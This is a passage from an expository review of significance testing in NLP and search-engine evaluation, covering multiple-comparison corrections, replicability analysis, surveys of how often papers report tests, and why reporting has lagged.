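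The Bonett–Price interval in effect adds one discordant item in favour of each system before applying the usual formula. If a new system wins four items out of 30 and loses none, the usual interval for the gain runs from 1 to 25 points and so excludes zero, even though four heads in four tosses of a fair coin has a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −2 to 27 points and so includes zero, consistent with that p-value. evalstats reports no statistics for test sets with fewer than 15 items.

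Better intervals reflect the uncertainty in small-benchmark scores more accurately, but they do not add statistical power and will often be too wide to distinguish the models.

### Many tests at once

If a researcher compares two equally good systems on 20 independent datasets and tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests and a significance level of 0.05, the threshold for each test is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, even if the datasets are related.

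The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. The researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.015, 0.04 and 0.30, Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all five, so only the first is significant. Holm's first four thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so the first three p-values are significant and the procedure stops at 0.04. Apart from its simplicity, there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

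Both corrections reduce power. Reaching 80% power in a single comparison takes 1.9 times as many items at a threshold of 0.0025 as at 0.05, so the earlier example would need about 3,000 items instead of 1,570.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary depends on the claim. A researcher claiming that a system is better on *every* dataset doesn't need one if p < 0.05 on each, because a dataset without a real gain would have only a 5% chance of passing. A researcher claiming gains only on the datasets that came out significant does need one.

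### On how many datasets a system is better

Many papers report the number of datasets with p < 0.05 as the number on which the new system is better. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this count can be too high or too low, and proposes an estimate that exceeds the true number at most 5% of the time.

Their example compares two parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with these p-values in order:

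0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979, 0.1662.

Only two are below 0.05, and Holm accepts only the first, for news magazines. But seven fairly small p-values in a row would be a strange coincidence if the parsers were equally good. To test whether Mate is better on at least u of the N datasets, Dror and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Assume the opposite, that Mate is better on at most u − 1 datasets. Then at least N − u + 1 of them show no real gain.
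2. Set aside the u − 1 smallest p-values, which may come from real gains.
3. Combine the rest by Fisher's method, which calculates how often that many p-values would have such a small product if none of the gains were real.
4. Start with u = 1 and raise it until the combined p-value exceeds 0.05. The last u that passed is the estimate.

For u = 5, the three largest p-values remain and combine to 0.045. For u = 6, two remain and combine to 0.083. Mate is therefore better on at least five of the seven kinds of text, with 95% confidence, although the method cannot identify all five.

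Fisher's method requires independent datasets. In a simulation with 100 partly related datasets and no real differences, it produced at least one false win in 23% of runs. Counting p-values below 0.05 did so in 94% of runs. A Bonferroni-based method, which multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1 (where N is the number of datasets) instead of combining p-values, did so in 4.6%. This method is safer for tasks such as classifying product reviews, where Dror and colleagues had 12 pairs of training and test domains but only four separate test sets. Counting p-values gave 10 wins out of 12, and the Bonferroni-based method gave 6.

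They also compared two part-of-speech taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages and wrongly concluded that MIMICK was better in at least 16. Their table shows MIMICK with higher accuracy in only 13. The p-values seem to have been computed in favor of whichever tagger scored higher in each language, so the method counted MIMICK's losses as wins. Of the six languages that the Holm procedure identified, MIMICK scored lower in Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, so only Hungarian, Chinese and Czech remain. The method is sound, but it needs one-sided p-values that all test for a gain by the same system.

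### Reporting the best of many variants

Developers often try many versions of a system and publish the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. If the gains vary independently, the best variant will lead the baseline by about 1.9 points on average, and there is a 64% chance that its lead will be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In practice the variants share a baseline and a test set, so their gains are correlated and the chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

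A developer can correct for all 20 variants, including the ones the paper leaves out, but readers can do this only if they know how many there were. It is usually better to choose the winner on development data and test it once on a test set that played no part in the choice, because a single comparison needs no correction.

Arawjo illustrates how unreliable choosing a prompt on a small sample can be. A small language model sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories using eight different prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets and picked the prompt that scored highest on them. That prompt was not the best one 43% of the time. With intervals corrected for all 28 pairs of prompts, 20 tickets were enough to rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% for 80 tickets. The 97% is probably optimistic, because a sample of 80 contains up to two thirds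 of the tickets used to determine which prompts are best and worst.

Adding data until a result becomes significant is another way of taking the best of several attempts. Card and colleagues warn that a researcher who keeps collecting and testing can always reach significance eventually. Testing only five times, after equal batches of data, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can avoid this by using a power calculation to fix the number of items in advance.

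## How many papers report significance tests

Several groups of researchers have read published papers and counted how many report a significance test. Their results range from 16% of papers that introduce benchmarks for large language models to about three quarters of 2015 papers on search engines. Each figure depends on which papers the researchers included and what they accepted as a test.

### General NLP conferences

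Dror and colleagues read the 196 long papers from the 2017 ACL conference and 37 papers published that year in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL). They kept the papers that compared at least two methods by experiment, which left 180 from the conference and 33 from the journal. Sixty-three of these conference papers (35%) and 18 of the journal papers (55%) reported statistical significance.

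They suggest that the journal's reviewers are stricter. The difference between the two rates has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 if the papers are treated as samples of what each venue publishes. But the journal's rate is based on only 33 papers, so its 95% interval is wide, from 38% to 70%. Authors who choose a journal may also be more careful, so the comparison is weak evidence about reviewing.

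A paper counted as reporting significance even if it tested only one of its results. The conference papers used 2.34 metrics on average, and 110 of the 180 used several datasets. The share of individual comparisons that were tested was therefore presumably well below 35%.

The rate appears to have halved a year later, but the two counts covered different sets of papers. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues found p-values in 73 of the 439 papers from ACL 2018, or 17%. Six papers used confidence intervals, and none used Bayesian methods. The 439 include papers without experiments, but leaving such papers out made little difference in 2017, when the 63 papers that reported tests were 35% of experimental long papers and 32% of all long papers. The 2018 count was also not limited to long papers, which may have lowered the rate, since short papers in the related field of information retrieval report tests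 less often than full papers.

The two surveys also used different criteria. A paper that marks its best scores as "significant" without further detail could count in the first survey but might not count as using p-values in the second. In 2017, 21 of the 63 papers did not name their test. Without them, the rate among all long papers would have been 21%, not far from the 17% of 2018. The apparent halving is therefore poor evidence that researchers were testing less.

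### Machine translation from 2010 to 2020

The survey by Marie and colleagues covers 11 years with the same coding rules, so it can show a change over time. They searched the field's online archive for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title, from the main conferences of the ACL and its sister organisations. They kept the 769 that compared the translation quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded:

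- which automatic metrics it used;
- whether people also judged the quality of the whole translations;
- whether it tested the significance of any difference between metric scores;
- whether it compared its results with scores copied from earlier papers;
- whether it used SacreBLEU, a tool that calculates BLEU in a standard way;
- if it copied scores, whether it confirmed that all the systems had used exactly the same data.

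The survey's annotators coded a translation paper "yes" if it reported at least one significance test on a metric, even if it made ten comparisons and tested only one. This was a low standard, and the annotators also did not judge whether the test was suitable. They coded a paper "no" if it tested only human ratings or mentioned no test, although some authors may have run tests without reporting them.

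The rate was highest in 2011, at 65%, or 26 of the 40 papers that qualified. That was the fewest qualifying papers of any year, and with so few, the rate can easily be 10 points higher or lower by chance. Marie and colleagues report a sharp fall from 2016 onwards, after which a large majority of papers had no test. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size over several years with 51 to 115 papers each.

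The rate can fall even if the number of papers reporting tests does not, because the number of translation papers grew quickly. In 2019 there were 115, so the same 26 papers would have been only 23%. Part of the fall could come from new authors who never adopted the practice rather than established ones who gave it up, but the survey does not separate the two groups. The fall also coincided with a rise in papers that copied their competitors' scores.

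Nearly every paper (98.8%) used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. So even the papers that ran significance tests usually tested only one metric, which can mislead. In a 2020 Japanese–English competition described in the survey, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5, a significant difference. On chrF, Tohoku-AIP-NTT was ahead by 0.536 to 0.535, which was not significant, and the human judges ranked it first. A paper that reported only the BLEU test would have counted in the survey as testing for significance, but it would have reported NiuTrans as the better system.

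Marie and colleagues released their annotations and planned to update them periodically. Their published figures end in 2020, before large language models were commonly used for translation.

### Human ratings of generated text

The translation survey counted only tests on automatic metrics. Evidence about tests on human ratings comes from text generation, which includes summarising documents and describing data in words as well as translating. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues, in which 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis of whether their results were significant. Only 13% stated their hypotheses explicitly. Without a stated hypothesis, a reader cannot tell whether the direction of a one-sided test was chosen before or after the ratings were seen.

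Gehrmann and colleagues also did their own count, using 66 papers published in 2021 at ACL, EMNLP and INLG, a conference on language generation. In 48 of these, people rated the output. Twelve of the 48 (25%) tested the ratings for significance, and none estimated in advance how many ratings they would need. Most collected ratings for the customary 100 items. The 25% is consistent with the earlier 23%, but its 95% interval is about 15% to 39%, so 48 papers are too few to detect a moderate change.

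Like Marie and colleagues, they recorded only whether a paper reported a test, not whether the test was correct, and they describe their figures as an upper bound. Readers can rarely run a missing test themselves, because only 2 of 65 papers released their systems' outputs on the test set and only 1 of 48 released the human ratings.

### Benchmarks for large language models

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences, three in NLP and three in machine learning. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 papers to decide which to include. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening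 wrongly rejected one of the nine that belonged in the review, so the sample probably misses some benchmarks.

The paper is usually cited for the result that 16% of papers used statistical tests, but it describes this figure in two ways. In the results, 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare scores, while in the recommendations, 16.0% "conducted any statistical testing". The first description is wider and fits the review's questionnaire better, because the question about the statistical methods each paper used to aggregate and compare its results gave "mean and variance" and "clustered standard deviations" as examples. If the wider description is correct, a paper could qualify with a standard deviation and no test, and fewer than 16% ran a significance test.

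Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice on statistics with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose creators reported standard deviations over several runs. These reflect variation between runs but not noise from the choice of problems.

It is also hard to know how consistently the reviewers applied the category. Two people independently coded 46 of the papers, and on average they agreed on 68% of answers. The published agreement rates for individual questions don't include the question about statistics. Reviewers answered that question in their own words, and a colleague sorted the answers into categories.

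The low rate in this group matters because benchmark papers, although written to introduce a test set and not to promote a system, also run existing models on the new benchmark and compare their scores. A reader who wants to know which model is better needs an estimate of the noise, just as with a paper that promotes a system. Most of the benchmark papers could have provided one with little work, because 81.3% of them based at least some of their scoring on exact matches with a correct answer, which gives a right-or-wrong score for each item.

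The assumption of random sampling would seldom have held, though. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain.

The review covers only conference papers. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and the reports in which developers announce new models, where many readers first see a comparison. Some of these model reports give error bars. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, includes the confidence intervals that Miller criticised.

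### Information retrieval

Papers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, report significance tests much more often than NLP papers do. Researchers in that field face a similar problem. They run two systems on the same search requests, which they call topics, and compare the systems' average scores.

The most detailed count, in Sakai's *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (2016), covers 1,055 papers from 2006 to 2015: 840 full papers from SIGIR, the field's leading conference, and 215 papers from *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* (TOIS), a leading journal. Sakai looked in each paper for a table or figure of average results that seemed to call for a significance test, and found one in 862 papers. The rest dealt with theory, speed or other topics that needed no test. Sakai then searched the 862 papers for words such as "statistical" and "test", read the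 relevant parts and assigned each paper to a category. One person made all these judgements, but examined every paper at least twice.

Of the 862 papers, 565 (66%) reported a significance test, including some that did not say which test they used. Another 42 reported no test but showed uncertainty another way, such as with confidence intervals or error bars. The remaining 255 (30%) did neither.

Later researchers often quote a higher figure. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, summarise the survey of 1,055 papers as showing that about 75% "currently" use some form of testing. That is the rate for 2015 alone, when 60 of 79 papers had a test or another indication of uncertainty, not the rate for all 1,055 papers or for the 862 over the whole decade.

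In 2006 the comparable figure was 41 of 71 papers, or 58%. Sakai tested the change between 2006 and 2015 and obtained a p-value of 0.019 and a 95% interval of 3 to 33 percentage points for the increase. The test treats papers as independent, which Sakai doubts, because authors copy the habits of papers they have read. Sakai also chose this comparison after seeing the yearly results.

Sakai's results suggest that reporting improved early on rather than steadily. The share of papers with neither a test nor another indication of uncertainty fell from 42% in 2006 to 26% in 2008. It then varied between 23% and 34% with no clear trend, and was 24% in 2015.

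Carterette (2017), in *But Is It Statistically Significant?*, surveyed more papers over a longer period, from 1995 to 2014. According to Urbano and colleagues, the survey covered 5,792 papers from the conferences SIGIR, CIKM and ECIR, and found tests in about 60% of full papers and 40% of short ones, with an increasing trend. The figure for full papers is lower than in 2015, as one would expect from a survey that includes the 1990s, when testing was not very popular in the field. For the years just before his own survey, Sakai quotes Sanderson and Zobel, who found tests in 12 of 26 papers from SIGIR 2003 and 2004.

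TOIS's written rules seem to have made little difference. The journal tells authors who report statistics to give the name of the statistic, its value, the degrees of freedom and the p-value. Yet 28% of its relevant papers reported no test or other indication of uncertainty, almost the same as the 30% at SIGIR.

### Unnamed, unsuitable and uncorrected tests

A claim of significance is of limited use if readers cannot tell how the authors arrived at it. At ACL 2017, a third of the papers that claimed significance did not name the test, compared with 3 of 18 in TACL. In information retrieval, most papers named the test but gave few details. Of the 565 papers that tested for significance, only 200 gave an exact p-value or the test statistic. The rest typically reported only that a result was significant at a level such as 0.05, so a reader cannot tell p = 0.049 from p = 0.002.

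Dror and colleagues judged the choice of test unsuitable in 6 of the 42 conference papers that named their test, and in none of the journal papers. They counted it as an error to use a t-test on right-or-wrong answers or on a metric that is not an average, such as F1 or BLEU, or to use a bootstrap on a small test set.

The t-test was the most common choice, with 17 papers, followed by the bootstrap with six. A t-test on right-or-wrong answers does little harm when there are many discordant items, so some of the six errors the survey counted may not have affected any conclusion. A paper could also treat sentences from one article as independent without the survey counting this as an error. The number of papers with wrong p-values could therefore be higher or lower than six of 42.

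Such a count also depends on which tests the people making it consider suitable. Dror and colleagues consider the Wilcoxon test applicable to most NLP experiments. Urbano and colleagues recommend that retrieval researchers stop using it, along with the sign test and a form of the bootstrap. They base this advice on 500 million p-values from simulated retrieval experiments with 25 to 100 topics, in which the t-test and the permutation test kept false positives at the intended rate. By their standard, the roughly one in four retrieval papers that use the Wilcoxon test would be using an unsuitable test, although most NLP guides would accept it.

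Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey by Amidei and colleagues in which 68 of 85 papers analysed human ratings as if the steps between scores were equal, which lowers the power of a test.

Corrections for multiple comparisons were rarer still. Of the 110 conference papers with several datasets, Dror and colleagues found only 3 that corrected for the number of tests, all with the Bonferroni method. In the journal, 4 of 19 did. These figures slightly overstate the neglect, because a paper with no test has nothing to correct. Only 63 conference papers reported significance, so at least 47 of the 110 had no test. If papers with tests were as likely as the others to use several datasets, about 38 of the 63 did so, and the 3 that made corrections were 8% of those. Some of the 38 may have claimed a significant gain on every dataset, which needs no correction. Even so, very few authors clearly considered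 the issue.

Sakai also calculated the statistical power for 133 retrieval papers that gave enough detail. Power was 99% or more in 38 of them and 50% or less in only 9. Sakai calculated power from the observed differences, so the 9 papers are those with a non-significant result, and there may be so few only because authors seldom publish such a result with its exact p-value. The figures are therefore not good evidence that sample sizes were large enough.

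### The word "significant" and what researchers understand by it

Many papers describe results as "significant" without reporting a test. Of the 255 retrieval papers in which Sakai found neither a test nor another indication of uncertainty, 167 described an improvement as "significant" or used a similar expression, sometimes in the abstract. These 167 were 19% of all the papers that needed a test. In some of them, the context made it clear that the word had its everyday meaning. In NLP, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues found the word "significant" in almost all the papers from ACL 2018, though only a sixth of the papers used p-values.

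Their questionnaire suggests that unfamiliarity with the terms is not the main difficulty. About 95% of the 55 researchers who replied said they knew what a confidence interval is, yet only 6 of the 439 papers used one. Most respondents had heard of Bayesian hypothesis testing but could not define a Bayes factor.

In the questionnaire, 86% of respondents expressed fair to complete confidence that they could interpret p-values, but according to Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about them.

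One of the two questions behind this finding is faulty. It describes a classifier whose accuracy rises from 38% to 39% with p > 0.05. Most people answered that an improvement this large has a probability of *more* than 1 in 20 of occurring by chance alone. The paper marks this as wrong and gives *less* than 1 in 20 as correct. For p > 0.05, the popular answer is right, except that it omits the assumption that the null hypothesis holds. Either the paper misprints p < 0.05 as p > 0.05, or it marks the answers wrongly. The other question, about significance at the 0.01 level, does not have this problem and is better evidence of confusion.

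### Comparing the counts

The main results are:

| Survey | Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dror and colleagues | 180 experimental long papers, ACL 2017 | Any report of significance | 35% |
| Dror and colleagues | 33 experimental papers, TACL 2017 | Any report of significance | 55% |
| Sadeqi Azer and colleagues | All 439 papers, ACL 2018 | p-values | 17% |
| Marie and colleagues | 40 translation papers from 2011, the peak year | A test on any difference in metric scores | 65% |
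| Van der Lee and colleagues | Text-generation papers, survey of 2021 | A statistical analysis of significance | 23% |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 48 papers with human ratings, 2021 | A test on the ratings | 25% |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmark papers, 2018 to 2024 | A test or an uncertainty estimate | 16% |
| Sakai | 862 retrieval papers, 2006 to 2015 | A significance test | 66% |
| Sakai | 79 retrieval papers from 2015 | A test or another indication of uncertainty | 76% |
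| Carterette | 5,792 retrieval papers, 1995 to 2014 | A significance test | About 60% of full papers, 40% of short ones |

The NLP rows cover three different kinds of paper, so the drop in their rates over time does not show that testing has collapsed. The 65% for 2011 is for translation papers alone, in the year with their highest rate. The 35% for 2017 is for long papers on 36 different tasks, and the 16% is for language-model benchmark papers, whose main product is a test set. These groups could have had different rates even if no researcher had changed their habits between 2011 and 2024.

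The reported share of papers with significance tests depends as much on the definition used as on the papers sampled. In the ACL 2017 data, 35% of experimental papers reported significance, 23% named their test, and 20% named a test that Dror and colleagues considered suitable. For retrieval, Sakai counted 565 papers with tests, which is 66% of those that needed one but 54% of all 1,055. A survey that switched from the strictest definition to the loosest between years would show a large increase even if practice had not changed.

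The general survey and the translation survey could both include long translation papers from ACL 2017, so they are not fully independent evidence that testing was uncommon that year.

The rates still differ too much for definitions alone to explain. Among retrieval papers, 66% met a fairly strict definition that required an actual test, while only 16% of benchmark papers met a looser one that probably admitted standard deviations. Applying the same definition to both would widen this gap. The two counts for human ratings used different samples but were within 2 percentage points of each other, so a rate of about one in four was probably typical of text generation at the time.

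The safest evidence of change over time comes from surveys that applied one set of rules to many years. The two with yearly results show opposite trends. Translation papers reported tests less often from 2016 onwards, whereas retrieval papers reported them more often in 2015 than in 2006. The two fields were about level in 2011, the only year for which both surveys give a figure. Marie and colleagues found tests in 65% of translation papers that year, and Sakai found a test or another indication of uncertainty in about 68% of retrieval papers.

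## Why reporting has lagged behind the calls

Machine translation researchers used significance tests less often after 2016, although the arguments for testing had not changed and free software was available. The surveys counted tests in papers but did not ask authors why a test was missing, so most explanations are inferences from the papers' other contents. Copying scores from other papers is an exception, because one survey counted how often authors did it.

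### Copied scores

Authors who compare their translation system with another can either run the other system or copy its score from an earlier paper. Marie and colleagues found that copying was rare before 2015 but occurred in nearly 40% of papers from 2019 and 2020. Copying saves the time and cost of rebuilding the other system, and authors often have little choice because its code may not be available. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021 in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). Authors claimed to link to their code in only 46% of submissions, and the true share may be about a third, because authors tend to overstate what they provide.

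Researchers cannot run a paired significance test using only a score copied from another paper. The test requires the competing system's translation of every sentence, and a results table gives only one number per system.

A researcher could still bootstrap the new system's output and treat the two scores as independent, assuming the copied score is equally noisy. But this gives up the advantage of pairing. Clark and colleagues estimated the noise from the choice of test sentences at about 1.6 BLEU for one Chinese–English system. Two independent scores with that much noise would have to differ by 4.4 BLEU to reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, so the method would miss nearly every gain of ordinary size.

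BLEU scores depend on how the scoring program splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese–English output in several ways and got 25.5 BLEU for the original text, 26.9 in lower case and 27.8 after heavier processing. SacreBLEU, the standardised BLEU scorer, prevents such discrepancies by recording its settings in a "signature", so that scores with the same signature are comparable. But each score is a single total for the whole test set, so a reader cannot tell how much a gain would vary on other sentences.

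Copied scores can also hide differences in training data. Marie and colleagues trained an English–German system several times, each time leaving out sentence pairs longer than a set limit. Lowering the limit from 120 to 60 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Such filtering is so routine that papers rarely mention it. A paired test would correctly show that the drop is significant, but a reader could easily attribute it to the wrong cause. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of translation papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that used different data.

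In 2011, when copying scores was rare, 65% of translation papers reported a significance test. If 40% of papers later copied scores and tested nothing, while the rest kept testing at the 2011 rate, copying alone would have lowered the overall rate to 39%. The real effect was probably smaller, because authors who copy a rival's score can still test variants of their own system, and the survey would have counted those tests.

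The lack of testing may also partly explain why authors copy scores, since those who never planned to test have less reason to rerun a rival's system. Copying can hardly explain why so few papers on language-model benchmarks report tests, because their authors usually run the models themselves.

### Judging by the size of the gain

An author who believes that a gain of 1 BLEU is always real has no reason to test it. Marie and colleagues found that translation papers mainly relied on the size of a gain to decide whether it was significant, and cited Dror and colleagues for the same observation about NLP in general. Most translation papers describe differences in BLEU as "small", "large" or "significant", although researchers have not agreed on what these words mean.

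The belief is often correct, since a gain of 1 BLEU would have been clearly significant on the 2010 test set that Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied. But researchers were already using rules of thumb back when most translation papers reported significance tests, so the rules cannot explain the decline unless people began to rely on them more.

Jindřich Libovický suggests a possible reason for the lag in a 2021 blog post about the survey, Machine Translation Weekly's *The Incredibility of MT Evaluation*. The first influential papers on neural translation, from 2014 and 2015, only needed to show that the approach was promising. Back-translation, which creates extra training data by machine-translating text from the target language, and splitting words into smaller units soon followed, with gains so large that nobody doubted them. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's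 language models, brought another large improvement. None of these papers needed a thorough evaluation, but later authors with much smaller gains may have copied their style.

Libovický presents this only as a belief. The timing fits, but copying also spread in those years, and the number of translation papers grew quickly. One check would be whether the papers that skip tests are mainly those with large gains. If papers with small gains skip them just as often, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation.

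### The cost of repeated runs

Testing over items takes little computing time once a researcher has both systems' outputs. On a test set of normal size, resampling takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

Measuring run variance takes much more compute than testing a gain over items. Five training runs take about five times as much compute as one, and ten attempts at every benchmark question require ten times as many model answers. *Show Your Work* (2019), the paper by Dodge and colleagues behind the first NLP reproducibility checklist, recommends what researchers should report about the experiments they have already run, not how many more they should run. Someone who has the compute for only one run can say so and still test the gain over items.

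Magnusson and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the cost of computing affects reporting. They looked for checklist answers that tend to vary together. In one such pattern, which accounted for 9% of the variation, submissions that reported running time and computing equipment tended not to report validation scores or summary statistics such as means and error bars. The researchers suggest that these experiments were too expensive to repeat many times. This is a guess about a correlation, and it concerns repeated runs, so it does not explain why authors leave out a significance test over items, which needs little computing. Cost may still reduce such testing indirectly, by encouraging authors to copy a rival's score instead of rerunning the system.

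### Doubts about the tests

Some authors may leave out a test because they do not know which one is valid. The guide by Dror and colleagues does not settle the question for cross-validation, which 23 of the 180 experimental conference papers in their survey used. In cross-validation, researchers divide their data into training and test portions several times and average the results. The test portions are not independent and may overlap. Dror and colleagues tentatively propose calculating a p-value for each division, then using the Bonferroni-based method for counting datasets with a real gain. A researcher would claim significance only if that method found a gain in every division, or in a number of divisions fixed beforehand.

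Of the 180 papers, 117 did not report statistical significance, so cross-validation can account for only a small part of the gap. Machine translation researchers have had two accepted tests since 2005, yet testing declined. In the survey by Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, most respondents were confident that they could interpret p-values, which gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty about tests keeps researchers from using them. Overconfident researchers would be more likely to use tests badly than to avoid them. Confusion therefore seems to explain the unsuitable tests in published papers better than it explains the missing ones.

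Other authors may doubt that significance tests are worth reporting at all, but such objections probably explain very few of the missing tests. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues note that researchers in statistics and psychology have debated the limits of p-values at length, while only a few NLP papers have discussed them. Authors who rejected p-values on principle would probably report something else, yet confidence intervals and Bayesian methods were almost absent from the papers at ACL 2018.

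### What reviewers ask for

If reviewers mainly want a higher score than the previous best, a significance test can only hurt an author, by showing that the gain might be noise. Marie and colleagues found signs that reviewers enforce existing habits. In a public collection of ACL 2017 reviews, one reviewer was "rather suspicious" because a paper reported METEOR scores but no BLEU. A few such comments are not enough to tell how often this happens.

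Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were generally more likely to be accepted. Summary statistics were one of only three exceptions, and submissions that claimed to report them had a lower acceptance rate than average. These submissions may have differed in other ways, and the pattern did not hold at every conference, but the result gives no sign that reviewers rewarded authors for reporting uncertainty.

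Some reviewers do object when a test is missing. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of significance tests among the weaknesses that reviewers raise at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Such complaints seem to be becoming more common. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that comments about statistical rigour rose from 2% of the criticisms in ICLR reviews for 2020–2022 to 7% for 2027. With about seven criticisms per review, that is a rise from roughly one such comment in every seven reviews to one in every two.

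The figures are approximate because a language model extracted the criticisms, and "statistical rigour" covers more than significance tests. Language models may also have written some of the new requests, since a detector flagged close to 45% of the 2026 reviews as generated or edited by a language model. If models routinely criticise missing error bars, the increase is weak evidence of what human reviewers value. More comments may not change decisions either. Gusev cites a randomised trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models made reviews 5.5–7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

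Many model comparisons are now published without peer review. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare AI models. They collected 231 benchmarks that 11 companies and other developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in a single release and 63.2% were used by only one developer, so for most of them a reader would not find a rival developer's own score to compare. Developers choose which results to highlight in these releases, and a conference cannot require them to report a significance test.

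### Software and a scoring guideline

Translation researchers have long had software for both common significance tests. The Moses toolkit includes the paired bootstrap, and MultEval includes approximate randomisation. Both were available while testing declined, so a lack of software was probably not the main obstacle. SacreBLEU has offered both tests since 2021, so researchers no longer need to install a second program. But they still need the outputs of both systems, so they cannot use it to test a score copied from another paper.

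For other tasks, the toolkit by Zhu and colleagues takes a file of two systems' scores and guides the user through comparing them, with default settings at each step. It could help researchers who are unsure how to test, but its existence is not evidence of how many of them use it.

Experience with scoring software suggests that new tools change researchers' habits slowly. In October 2017 the developers of Moses added a warning to its BLEU script that scores depend on how the user splits text into words and are unlikely to be consistent across research groups. Marie and colleagues found that papers still often reported the script's scores and compared them with scores from other papers. SacreBLEU, released in 2018, gradually became more popular but was still far from standard in 2020.

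Under the four-point score that Marie and colleagues propose, a paper earns one point for each of these:

- it uses a human evaluation or a metric that matches human judgement better than BLEU does;
- it tests statistical significance;
- it calculates all its scores itself, or uses a tool such as SacreBLEU to make copied scores comparable;
- it compares systems trained and tested on exactly the same data, where the claim requires this.

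The third point conflicts somewhat with the second. An author who copies a rival's SacreBLEU score can earn the third point but cannot run a paired test on that comparison. The author can still earn the second point by testing something else, such as two variants of the new system, so a paper could score four out of four without testing its main claim. The second point could prevent this by requiring a test of the comparison behind that claim.

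The average score of the surveyed papers fell over the decade, except for an improvement in the last year, which Libovický links to renewed discussion of automatic metrics. That improvement came before the guideline, so it is not evidence that the guideline works. The paper that proposed the guideline won an award at ACL 2021, so many translation researchers have probably heard of the guideline, but the paper's counts stop too early to show whether anyone followed it.

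### What the first checklist showed

In 2020 the NLP conferences began to require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with their submissions. Authors had to state whether they reported various details, but they did not have to report them. One item asked about summary statistics, and its wording varied:

| Conference | What the item asked for | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | Expected validation performance, or the mean and variance for different numbers of tuning trials | 23.7% |
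| ACL 2021 | Much the same | 32.0% |
| NAACL 2021 | Any summary statistics, such as a mean, variance or error bars | 45.0% |
| EMNLP 2021 | The same as NAACL 2021 | 51.0% |

The share of "yes" answers at EMNLP more than doubled in a year, but Magnusson and colleagues attribute the increase to the item's broader wording, not to better reporting. On most other items, answers hardly differed between conferences. None of the four versions had an item for significance tests.

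To see whether the checklist had improved reporting, Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018. Reporting rates were higher in the checklist answers for eight of the ten comparable items. This may reflect a real improvement, but the comparison is between authors' own claims and what independent readers found, which can differ greatly. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference with a similar checklist, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%.

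Some authors did not take the checklist seriously. In 664 of the 10,405 submissions, they answered "yes" to every item, including some that probably did not apply. These submissions had acceptance rates 3 to 10 points below the average for their conference, which suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers. Still, about 77% of reviewers at two of the conferences found the checklist somewhat or very useful.

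### The current rules

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, introduced a broader checklist in December 2021. In *Arr Changes December* (2021), it described the checklist as "intended to inform and educate". In one question of the current version, ACL Rolling Review asks authors who ran experiments whether they reported descriptive statistics, such as "error bars around results", and whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or "just a single run".

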